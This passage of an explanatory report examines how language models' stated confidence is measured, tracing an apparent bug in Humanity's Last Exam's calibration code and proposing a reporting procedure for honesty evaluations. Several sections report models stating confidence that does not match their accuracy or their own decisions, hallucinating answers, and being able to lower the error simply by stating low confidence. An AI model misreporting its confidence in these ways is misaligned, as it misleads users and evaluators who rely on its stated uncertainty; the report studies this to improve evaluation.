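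Choosing between recalibration methods is harder still, since all the candidates may be close to calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on their ten classifiers. The method that scored best on the standard 15-bin measure also had the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for only three of the classifiers. With their own way of choosing bins, the number rose to seven.

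## The calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing language models, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its leaderboard lists a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. Some of the published errors are too small to have been calculated from every answer, most likely because a bug in the code leaves out the answers a model is most confident about.

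### The questions and the prompt

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, 14% require looking at an image, and 24% are multiple-choice. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question was rejected if the models answered it correctly or, for multiple-choice questions, did better than guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter and went to human reviewers.

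The model is prompted to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% in that answer. The number is therefore an answer confidence and is not folded. Another model, o3-mini, marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official one.

The filter makes overconfidence look worse for the models used to filter the questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to its answers on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 of them right. The filter removes those 800 questions. If the model gives the same answers to the remaining 200, it will get them all wrong while still stating 80% confidence. Later models were not used to filter the questions, but the filter affects their results to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

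### Results from 2025 and 2026

The metric is the RMS calibration error, in percentage points. The first results were very poor. The table combines models from before and after the benchmark's release, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*.

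| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

These figures are now out of date. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The next two models were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20, the lowest on the leaderboard, and 51.

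Some of the measured error comes from faulty questions and answer keys. A model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the faulty questions and keys and tested models on both versions of the exam. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 46.8%, and its calibration error fell from 40 to 32. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition of the exam.

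### What the code does

Scale Labs credits the calculation to code by Dan Hendrycks, one of the exam's senior authors, and colleagues, and uses its default settings. The formula in *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, sorts the predictions by confidence, divides them into bins of 100 and sums over all the bins. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, part of a software library, reproduces a function from one of Hendrycks's code repositories that is meant to do the same. It works as follows:

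1. Sort the answers from the lowest stated confidence to the highest.
2. Divide the number of answers by 100 and round down to get the number of bins.
3. Put 100 answers in each bin, and extend the last bin to include any left over, so that it holds between 100 and 199.
4. For each bin except the last, square the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and multiply it by the bin's share of all the answers.
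5. Add up the results and take the square root.

The omission in step 4 comes from a loop that runs over one bin fewer than the list contains. Programmers often write such a loop when a list holds bin edges, because eleven edges make ten bins. Here the list holds the bins themselves, so the loop skips the last one, which contains the most confident answers because they are sorted in ascending order of confidence.

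With all 2,500 answers, the last bin holds 100 of them, or 4%. If one answer has no usable confidence, the remaining 2,499 make only 24 bins, and the last one holds 199, or 8%. If a model gives 100% confidence to more answers than the last bin holds, which of them drop out depends on how the sorting program orders ties. With between 100 and 199 answers in total, there is only one bin, so the loop never runs and every model gets a perfect score of zero.

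The shares in step 4 are still fractions of all the answers, including the missing ones. Leaving out a bin therefore removes a term that cannot be negative, so it can lower the error but never raise it. Let w be the last bin's share of the answers and g its gap:

(reported error)² = (full error)² − w × g²

If a model gives 100 wrong answers with 100% confidence and is perfectly calibrated on the other 2,400, its full error is √(0.04 × 1²), or 20 points, but the code reports zero. Because g cannot exceed 1, the full error is at most √(r² + w) for a reported error of r. The 20 on the leaderboard could therefore mean a full error of up to 28 if the last bin holds 100 answers, or 35 if it holds 199. For o1's 83, the limits are only 85 and 88. The omission therefore makes low reported errors more uncertain than high ones.

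Other versions of the function include every bin. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), which tests whether models stick to facts when users contradict them, prints one such adaptation, with bins of 50. The library's code alone therefore does not establish what the exam's own script does. *HLE-Verified* states that it follows the official script and gives the library's two default settings, but it describes the 100 as a smoothing parameter rather than a bin size. The published results are a better test of what the script does.

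### Errors that are too small

An RMS calibration error that covers every answer cannot be smaller than the absolute signed gap. Let wₖ be the share of answers in bin k, gₖ its gap and G the signed gap, which equals Σ wₖgₖ. Then

0 ≤ Σ wₖ(gₖ − G)² = Σ wₖgₖ² − G²

so the RMS calibration error, √(Σ wₖgₖ²), is at least |G|. This holds for any choice of bins.

The signed gap can be calculated from mean confidence and accuracy alone. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used the exam's evaluation procedure and reported both figures for four models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* The signed gaps in the table are calculated from those figures.

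| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Reported RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34.7 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 58.9 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 82.6 | 80 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85.0 | 83 |

All four calibration errors are smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Rounding could explain this for o3, but not for the other three models. For o1, the mean confidence was at least 92.5% before rounding and the accuracy at most 8.05%, so the gap was at least 84.4 points, while the error was at most 83.5.

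Omitting the last bin would produce errors of about this size. If o1's gap were the same in every bin, leaving out 4% to 8% of the answers would reduce its error from 85 to between 82 and 83. For o3-mini, it would reduce the error from 83 to between 79 and 81.

Han and colleagues may also have calculated the three columns from different sets of answers. The accuracy and error for o1 and o3-mini match those in Phan and colleagues' paper, so the mean confidence could come from another run. Or missing answers may have been counted as wrong in the accuracy but left out of the other two columns. Accuracy on the remaining answers would then be higher and the gap smaller. To remove the contradiction, about 10% of the answers from o1 and o3-mini would have to be missing, and about 5% of those from o4-mini.

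A misprint is also possible. In another of Han and colleagues' tables, on easy mathematics problems, o1 has an accuracy of 93.3%, a mean confidence of 100% and an error of only 4. One omitted bin could hardly explain such a small error, because it would have to hold nearly half of the answers. The accuracy was probably 96.3%, since Han and colleagues write that no model's accuracy changed from an earlier run, in which o1 scored 96.4%.

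### Random numbers in place of confidence

Han and colleagues also replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, without changing the answers. They meant this as a baseline that a well-calibrated model should beat. It is also a good test of the code, because the distribution of the random numbers is known, so the correct result can be calculated from the accuracy alone.

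Let a be the accuracy and c the random confidence, both as fractions. The random numbers have nothing to do with which answers are right, so accuracy is about a at every level of confidence and the gap is c − a. Averaging its square over the whole range gives

full error = √( ∫₀¹ (c − a)² dc ) = √( 1/12 + (0.5 − a)² )

If the code drops the most confident share d of the answers, the integral stops at 1 − d:

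error without the last bin = √( [(1 − d − a)³ + a³] / 3 )

For o3, a is 0.203. The first formula gives 41 points. The second gives 38 points when d is 4% and 35 points when d is 8%.

| Model | Error with all bins | Error without the last bin | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 | 35–38 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 43 | 37–40 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 47 | 40–43 | 42 |
| o1 | 51 | 44–48 | 45 |

All four published figures fall within the range expected when the last bin is omitted, and they are 4 to 6 points below the result when all bins are included. Chance would move each figure by only about half a point. Missing answers are no longer a plausible explanation, since almost half of o1's answers would have to be missing to bring 51 down to 45. The mean confidence no longer matters either, because the random numbers average about 50%.

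The omitted bin is therefore the best explanation of both tables, at least for Scale AI's figures from April 2025. It also affects the current leaderboard if the code has not changed. The leaderboard still has rows matching o3's accuracy of 20.3% and calibration error of 34, and o4-mini's 18.1% and 57.

The fault can only lower the measured error, so it does not overturn the main finding about the early models. Apart from the effects of the filter and the faulty answer keys, GPT-4o and o1 were at least as badly calibrated as the published figures suggest.

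### Why o3 had a lower error

o3's calibration error was 34, far below o1's 83, although its accuracy was only 12 points higher. Han and colleagues found that o1 gave most of its answers high confidence, while o3's confidence values were spread almost evenly over the scale. Random confidence values for o3's answers gave an error of 36, which Han and colleagues did not consider significantly different from o3's own. The other three models did much worse than random values.

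When the most confident answers were included, a plot with ten equal-width bins showed no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy. If accuracy were exactly 20% at every confidence level, answers at 95% confidence would be 75 points overconfident and those at 5% would be 15 points underconfident. Han and colleagues conclude that o3's error was lower because its confidences were more evenly spread. They add that, because most models did badly on the exam, a model can reduce its error just by stating lower confidence on average.

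They tested o3 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K to see whether it was less confident about everything. All four models answered about 96% or 97% of these problems correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | RMS error | Mean confidence, changed prompt | RMS error, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 | 90% | 9 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3 | 99% | 3 |
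| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 |

On these problems, o3 was underconfident and had the highest error of the four, at 24. Its error of 34 on the exam came from overconfidence.

The changed prompt also included a request to explain the confidence score. The model o3 still did not explain its scores, but it stopped giving confidences below 50%, and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 with almost no change in accuracy. The low confidences had therefore depended on the wording of the prompt, and Han and colleagues had found no obvious pattern in when o3 gave them.

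The confidence scores did carry some information. Mean confidence was 29 points lower on the exam than on GSM8K for o3, and 22 points lower for o4-mini, which is some sign that both models' confidence varied with the difficulty of the test. However, distinguishing a harder test from an easier one is much easier than telling which of two exam answers is wrong.

### What a low error shows about honesty

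Phan and colleagues described confident wrong answers on the exam as a sign of hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it does not know. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* omits this description from the same passage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses two extreme cases to explain why calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has an error of zero, even though it made up every answer, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100.

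The first model's stated confidence is accurate, even if it isn't useful. A constant forecast, like the commuter's 40%, can also produce a low error. If o1 had stated 43% for every answer instead of averaging 93%, its error would have been about 35 points, close to o3's. If it had always stated 8%, its error would have been about 3 points, all of it from the noise floor.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026), which asks models to prove 398 theorems from recent computer science papers, found something similar. Claude Opus 4.8 at its "xhigh" setting had an RMS error of 2.0 points, but only nine of its proofs (2.3%) were accepted. The paper warns that a model would get such an error by stating a confidence near its low success rate, so the error does not show that the model can recognise its rare successes. The paper used the same released code with bins of 40. If that code has the same loop, the calculation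 left out 78 proofs, almost a fifth of the total, including any successes the model was most sure of.

The best calibration error on the 2026 leaderboard, 20, is better evidence than o3's was. The model that achieved it is right 46.5% of the time, and random confidences would give a model with that accuracy an error between 25 and 27 without the last bin. Nearly all the other models on the leaderboard do worse than random confidences would. But a constant confidence of 46.5% would have given an error of about 5. The error of 20 therefore shows that the model's confidence was not wildly exaggerated on average, but not whether it was more confident when it was right.

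A high error is stronger evidence of a problem. When o1's average stated confidence is 93% and its accuracy is 8%, neither bins nor a few faulty answer keys can explain the gap. The filter could explain some of it, because it removed questions that models could answer. But even a large error does not establish that a model is concealing doubt, since it may have no better estimate of its chances to report. The change in o3's confidence on GSM8K is more direct evidence about honesty. Asking o3 for an explanation raised its average confidence by six points while its accuracy barely changed, so at least one set of confidence figures did not match what it had reason to believe.

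## A reporting procedure for honesty evaluations

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than most of the tests described so far, which give a calibration error and little else. Its benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, fifty each on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The main measure is the Brier score, but the paper also reports accuracy, a ten-bin ECE, signed gaps for each kind of question and smoothed reliability diagrams.

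*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, because the ECE does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident. Its eleven models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. That 9-point gap combines opposite errors, since the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia.

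Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public reports on nine model families, although the same developers have written down what they expect of their models' stated uncertainty.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires that Claude's stated uncertainty fit the evidence and that Claude not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". The first requirement concerns what Murphy called quality, and the second what he called consistency. A set of notes by another writer, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, describes an evaluation of how well Claude follows the document. The evaluation groups calibration with truthfulness and avoiding deception under honesty, so a single honesty score could not show whether the model's probabilities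 were accurate.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An early version of the Spec already had "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec.

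These requirements do not specify how closely a stated confidence of 80% must match the observed frequency, or how to measure the match, so evaluators have to decide both.

### Eight steps

Weather services have already dealt with many of the same problems. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) set out what they consider best practice at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They recommend judging forecasts by a proper score that suits the decisions people make with the forecasts, and adding measures of calibration and discrimination that show developers what to fix.

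The following procedure borrows from weather practice where it can. The steps marked as proposals adapt it to language models.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. State the event coding, print the prompt and do not fold | Exact event definitions are weather practice, as in Bickel and Kim; the rest is a proposal |
| 2. Publish each forecast with its outcome | Proposal |
| 3. Show how many forecasts took each stated value | Weather practice, as in Bickel and Kim |
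| 4. Draw the calibration curve with bands | Weather practice, from Bröcker and Smith |
| 5. Give the signed gap overall, below 50% and above 50% | The overall gap is weather practice, as in Bickel and Kim; the split at 50% is a proposal |
| 6. Give the Brier score beside that of a constant base-rate forecast | Weather practice, as in Loveday and colleagues |
| 7. Ask a sample of the questions in negated form | Proposal, using the test of Li and colleagues |
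| 8. If the report includes an ECE, give it under several binnings | Proposal |

### The coding, the prompt and the raw data

A report on a language model should first state what y = 1 means, such as "the question resolved yes" or "the grader marked the model's answer correct", because the sign of every later gap depends on this coding. The definition should be as exact as the one in the Bureau's thunderstorm forecasts, which give the chance of at least one lightning strike within 10 kilometres during a fixed 24-hour period.

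Readers also need the prompt, since the models in KalshiBench interpreted the same instructions differently. The ConfidenceBench prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. Many models stated about 25% on the unknowable questions, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

An honesty evaluation should also ask the model for its probability directly. Anthropic applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. Lu obtained forecasts by having models write a scene between two famous forecasters, and those forecasts are closer to performative assertions.

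One practical reason not to fold forecasts is that readers can fold them later but can't recover the original forecasts from a folded diagram. A folded plot can still be a useful addition where the answer labels are arbitrary.

Publishing the data means releasing a file with one row per question, containing the stated probability, the outcome and a label for any group of related questions. Others can then redraw the curve with different bins or check the code, which would have exposed the missing bin in Humanity's Last Exam at once. A list of probabilities and outcomes would not reveal the questions, so a benchmark such as ConfidenceBench, which keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in training data, could still publish one.

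Such a list would also clear up an inconsistency in its results. A human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the volunteer scored 70.5% overall, but 88%, 92%, 56% and 28% in the four categories. Each category has fifty questions, so the overall figure should be 66%.

Refusals need their own label in the file. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence, so that models do not benefit from declining hard questions. But random answers to four-option questions are right 25% of the time, so these invented forecasts are perfectly calibrated. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions, so if its ECE includes the refusals, that share of the forecasts came from the scoring rule rather than from the model.

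Counts for each stated value show how much a model rounds. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was correct to within a given number of years. Four of the six chat models gave only rounded probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, rounded 18% of the time. Michael and colleagues also put answers with exactly 100% confidence in a separate bin, which keeps claims of certainty apart from claims of 95%.

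A CORP curve avoids what Loveday and colleagues call ad hoc choices, such as ten equally spaced bins. It should have consistency bands like those for Niamey. For a language model, the unpooled frequencies should appear beside the curve, because CORP would hide any real fall in accuracy at high confidence.

### Showing the direction of the error

The overpredictor's 100 forecasts of 30% came true 20% of the time, and its 100 forecasts of 70% came true 60% of the time, yet together they looked perfectly calibrated after folding. Three summaries can show this hidden error. The table compares the overpredictor with two other forecasters who also give 100 forecasts at each value.

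| Forecaster | Frequency at 30% and at 70% | Right at a stated 70% after folding | Signed gap below and above 50%, in points | Over- and underconfidence in V-ECE, in points | Log-odds slope and intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpredictor | 20%, 60% | 70% | +10, +10 | 5, 5 | 1.06, −0.49 |
| Underpredictor | 40%, 80% | 70% | −10, −10 | 5, 5 | 1.06, +0.49 |
| Overconfident | 40%, 60% | 60% | −10, +10 | 10, 0 | 0.48, 0 |

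The signed gaps for forecasts above and below 50% are the easiest to read. They have the same sign when the forecaster overpredicts or underpredicts, and opposite signs when it is overconfident. The overall gap is not enough by itself, because it would be zero for the overconfident forecaster. Forecasts of exactly 50% belong to neither side and need a separate line.

For answer confidence, the overall gap already measures overconfidence in the everyday sense, and a breakdown by topic or difficulty is more informative than a split at 50%. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models that had to guess an age at death to within one year were 34.2% confident on average but had only a 9.6% chance of being right. The models tended to be underconfident when the permitted range was wide.

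The second summary comes from *V-ECE*, which divides the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Let s be +1 for forecasts above 50% and −1 for those below, and let c(p) be the true frequency at p:

overconfidence = average of max(0, s × (p − c(p)))

underconfidence = average of max(0, s × (c(p) − p))

If no forecast is exactly 50%, the two parts add up to the whole calibration error. The overpredictor's 70% forecasts are 10 points too far from 50%, while its 30% forecasts are 10 points too close, so each part is 0.05. In this example, folding in effect subtracts one part from the other, leaving zero, so the split shows an error that the folded diagram does not. But the underpredictor gets the same two numbers, so the split does not show which outcome the forecaster favours.

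The third summary is Cox's straight line in log-odds, which for the overpredictor passes through both points:

slope = (0.405 + 1.386) / (0.847 + 0.847) ≈ 1.06

intercept = (0.405 − 1.386) / 2 ≈ −0.49

The numbers in the slope are the log-odds of 60%, 20%, 70% and 30%, with the minus signs resolved. The negative intercept indicates overprediction, and the line maps a stated 50% to 38%. The slope is slightly above 1 because a 10-point error is larger on the log-odds scale at 30% than at 70%. With 100 independent forecasts at each value, the standard errors are about 0.16 for the intercept and 0.19 for the slope. The intercept is therefore clearly below zero, but the slope is indistinguishable from 1.

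With real forecasts, evaluators fit the line to the individual outcomes by logistic regression. The line can describe only errors that follow a straight line in log-odds. It would fit the Weather Channel's forecasts poorly, because their error was large at 20% and almost zero between 40% and 90%. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so evaluators have to replace them, perhaps with 1% and 99%. The replacement can change the result for a model that often states 100%.

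The signed gaps are the best default because they need no fitting. The log-odds line is also useful when there are many forecasts and the error is spread across the scale. In the blood-cell experiment from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among the novices who practised with cautious probabilities. The cause of this improvement wasn't clear from the squared error alone, but the change in slope showed that their judgements had become less extreme.

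### Murphy's three parts of the Brier score

In 1973, Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose several forecasts share the value f, and the event happens with frequency o. Their average Brier score is

(f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is the variation in the outcomes that remains even if the forecaster states the right frequency. Averaging over all the stated values, and writing ō for the base rate, gives

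Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error, so despite the name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between stated values, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rate.

The formula is exact if every bin contains a single stated value. Loveday and colleagues note that its three parts then equal the miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty terms of CORP, provided the observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

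The overpredictor has a reliability of 0.01, a resolution of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.24:

0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21

After folding, every forecast is 70% and 70% of them are right:

0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21

Folding has removed both the calibration error and the resolution. Before folding, the forecaster beats a constant forecast of 40% by 0.03, but afterwards its forecasts are all the same, so it appears unable to tell events apart. The comparison in step 6 should therefore use the base rate of the unfolded outcomes.

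### A low ECE from staying near the base rate

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (October 2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show why the comparison is necessary. They compare three sources of confidence in small Qwen2.5 models: the model's stated confidence, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers), and the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. The table covers 842 test questions on facts and mathematics, with an accuracy of 28%.

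| Source of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of samples | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. A constant forecast of the base rate would score 0.202, so stated confidence improves on it by 0.031 and agreement between samples by 0.056. Agreement has a larger calibration error but twice the resolution, which more than compensates. Stated confidence keeps its ECE low by staying near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, it never exceeded 50%.

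A user would not have seen those values, however. The models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and Ghosh and colleagues converted the labels into probabilities. They describe the resulting confidence as calibrated. When they asked for a number instead, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90% or higher. Accuracy on the questions was 28%, so an ECE computed from those numbers would have been very high. The low figure in the table reflects adjusted confidence, and a report should state whether its figures were calculated before or after any such adjustment.

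### Negated questions and several binnings

Asking about both a statement and its negation separates a bias towards whatever the prompt states from a bias towards judging the events likely. The report should give the signed and absolute differences between 100% and the sum of the two probabilities, as measured by Li and colleagues. A similar test for answer confidence is to show the model its answer and ask for the probability that the answer is wrong.

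A sample is enough because outcomes add no randomness to this measurement. Qwen3.8-27B's absolute violation of 12 points suggests a standard deviation of about 15, so the average sum over 100 pairs would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The signed gap for 100 forecasts near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, because each outcome is either 0 or 1.

Evaluators can then report the ECE as a supplement, because readers will want to compare it with older results. They should compute it with at least ten and twenty equal-width bins and with one bin per common stated value. Equal-count bins are useful if they keep tied values together. In the table above, the probe's ECE is nearly level with that of stated confidence at ten bins, but going to fifteen raises it by almost half and makes the probe clearly worse.

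Smoothed ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed, replaces bins with weighted averages. At each point on the scale, it averages the errors of nearby forecasts, giving the closest ones the most weight. It uses the data to set how far "nearby" extends. This avoids a problem with bins, where moving an edge slightly can put a 90% forecast in a different bin.

Smoothing can still change the measured gap between two models. In ConfidenceBench, it widens the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose binned ECEs are 0.069 and 0.086 and whose smoothed ECEs are 0.059 and 0.115. Opposite errors at neighbouring values can also cancel under smoothing, and the smoothed ECE of the overpredictor's folded forecasts would also be zero. Smoothed ECE is not always more accurate than binned ECE. When *V-ECE* tested both on classifiers with a known calibration error, smoothed ECE did worse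 than fifteen equal-count bins, which did about as well as the paper's own method. Those classifiers gave continuous probabilities, so the result may not carry over to models that give only a few round numbers.

### If a leaderboard needs one number

A leaderboard has to rank models by a single number instead of the results of all eight steps. The Brier score is the best choice because it needs no bins and penalises both miscalibration and a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also depends on how hard the questions are for the model, so the leaderboard should report the constant forecast's score beside it.

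ConfidenceBench compares every model with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence. Five of the fifteen models do worse. But the models are right more than half the time, compared with a quarter for the guesser, so a fairer reference for each model is the score it would get by always stating its own accuracy a as its confidence, which is a(1 − a).

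| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant at own accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

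The first three have almost the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets much of its score from being right more often, while the volunteer's confidence was the most informative. With an accuracy of 66%, the volunteer's improvement would be even larger. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models below the guesser's standard, yet its confidence was better than a constant confidence would have been.

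Models should still be ranked by the Brier score rather than the improvement, because a model that is always right and always certain would have an improvement of zero. The improvement can also come from telling easy kinds of question from hard ones. If the volunteer had stated the accuracy achieved in each category, the score would have been about 0.157, enough to achieve roughly half of the improvement over a single constant. Loveday and colleagues use a similar stricter reference, a forecast based on the long-term climate of each place and day of the year, which is known in advance, unlike the best constant.

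No single score suits every user. The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold at which someone might act, such as the 60% chance of a thunderstorm above which a city cancels its fireworks. Loveday and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another proper score, gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, and that two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. The logarithmic score might be a reasonable choice for a leaderboard of medical questions, where small risks matter.

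### Small samples and related questions

Many honesty evaluations have only a few hundred questions, too few for a detailed curve. The signed gap and the Brier score use all the forecasts at once, so they remain useful. If a model is calibrated, the variance of an outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is also its expected Brier score. The standard error of the signed gap is then approximately

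√(Brier score / N)

For Claude Opus 4.6 on 200 questions, the standard error of the signed gap is about √(0.103/200), or 2.3 points, so a gap of less than about 4.5 points could easily be due to chance. Asking each question three times gives less information than asking 600 different questions, because a model that misunderstands a question will often do so each time. The standard deviations in the ConfidenceBench results describe variation between runs on the same questions, not how much the scores would change with new ones. One volunteer is too little evidence to rank people against models.

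The bands in step 4 matter most for small tests, because a bare curve looks equally precise with 200 questions or 20,000.

Related questions make the usual intervals too narrow. Suppose 200 questions come in groups of five, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. They carry as much information as

200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 67

independent questions, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. For thunderstorm forecasts, Loveday and colleagues handle this by resampling whole blocks of space and time instead of single forecasts. For a language model, the evaluator can put questions about the same election, document or theorem into one group, draw whole groups at random with replacement, recalculate the gap and the Brier score, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only a handful of groups even this interval is unreliable,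 and the report should give their number.

### Calibrated but not sincere

None of these measurements shows that a model states what it believes. For example, over most of the Australian tropics in summer, the Bureau's procedure is to raise the forecast chance of thunderstorms to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which puts a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. The edited forecasts might be well calibrated, but they would not be direct statements of what the meteorologists believed.

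A proper score does not solve this. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that the Brier score rewards honest reporting, which is true for a forecaster trying to get a good score. But the ConfidenceBench prompt does not mention the score, and a model has no evident reason to optimise it during the test.

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its behaviour is more informative. Ghosh and colleagues also let their models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90% or more.

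The stated number and the decision cannot both reflect the same belief, unless the models misunderstood the scoring. That is possible, since the largest had only 7 billion parameters. Stated numbers and decisions had a rank correlation of −0.07 over all the questions, so the numbers predicted these models' decisions poorly. An evaluator can offer the same choice on the questions chosen for negation, vary the penalty for a wrong answer, and report how often the model's decision contradicts its stated probability.
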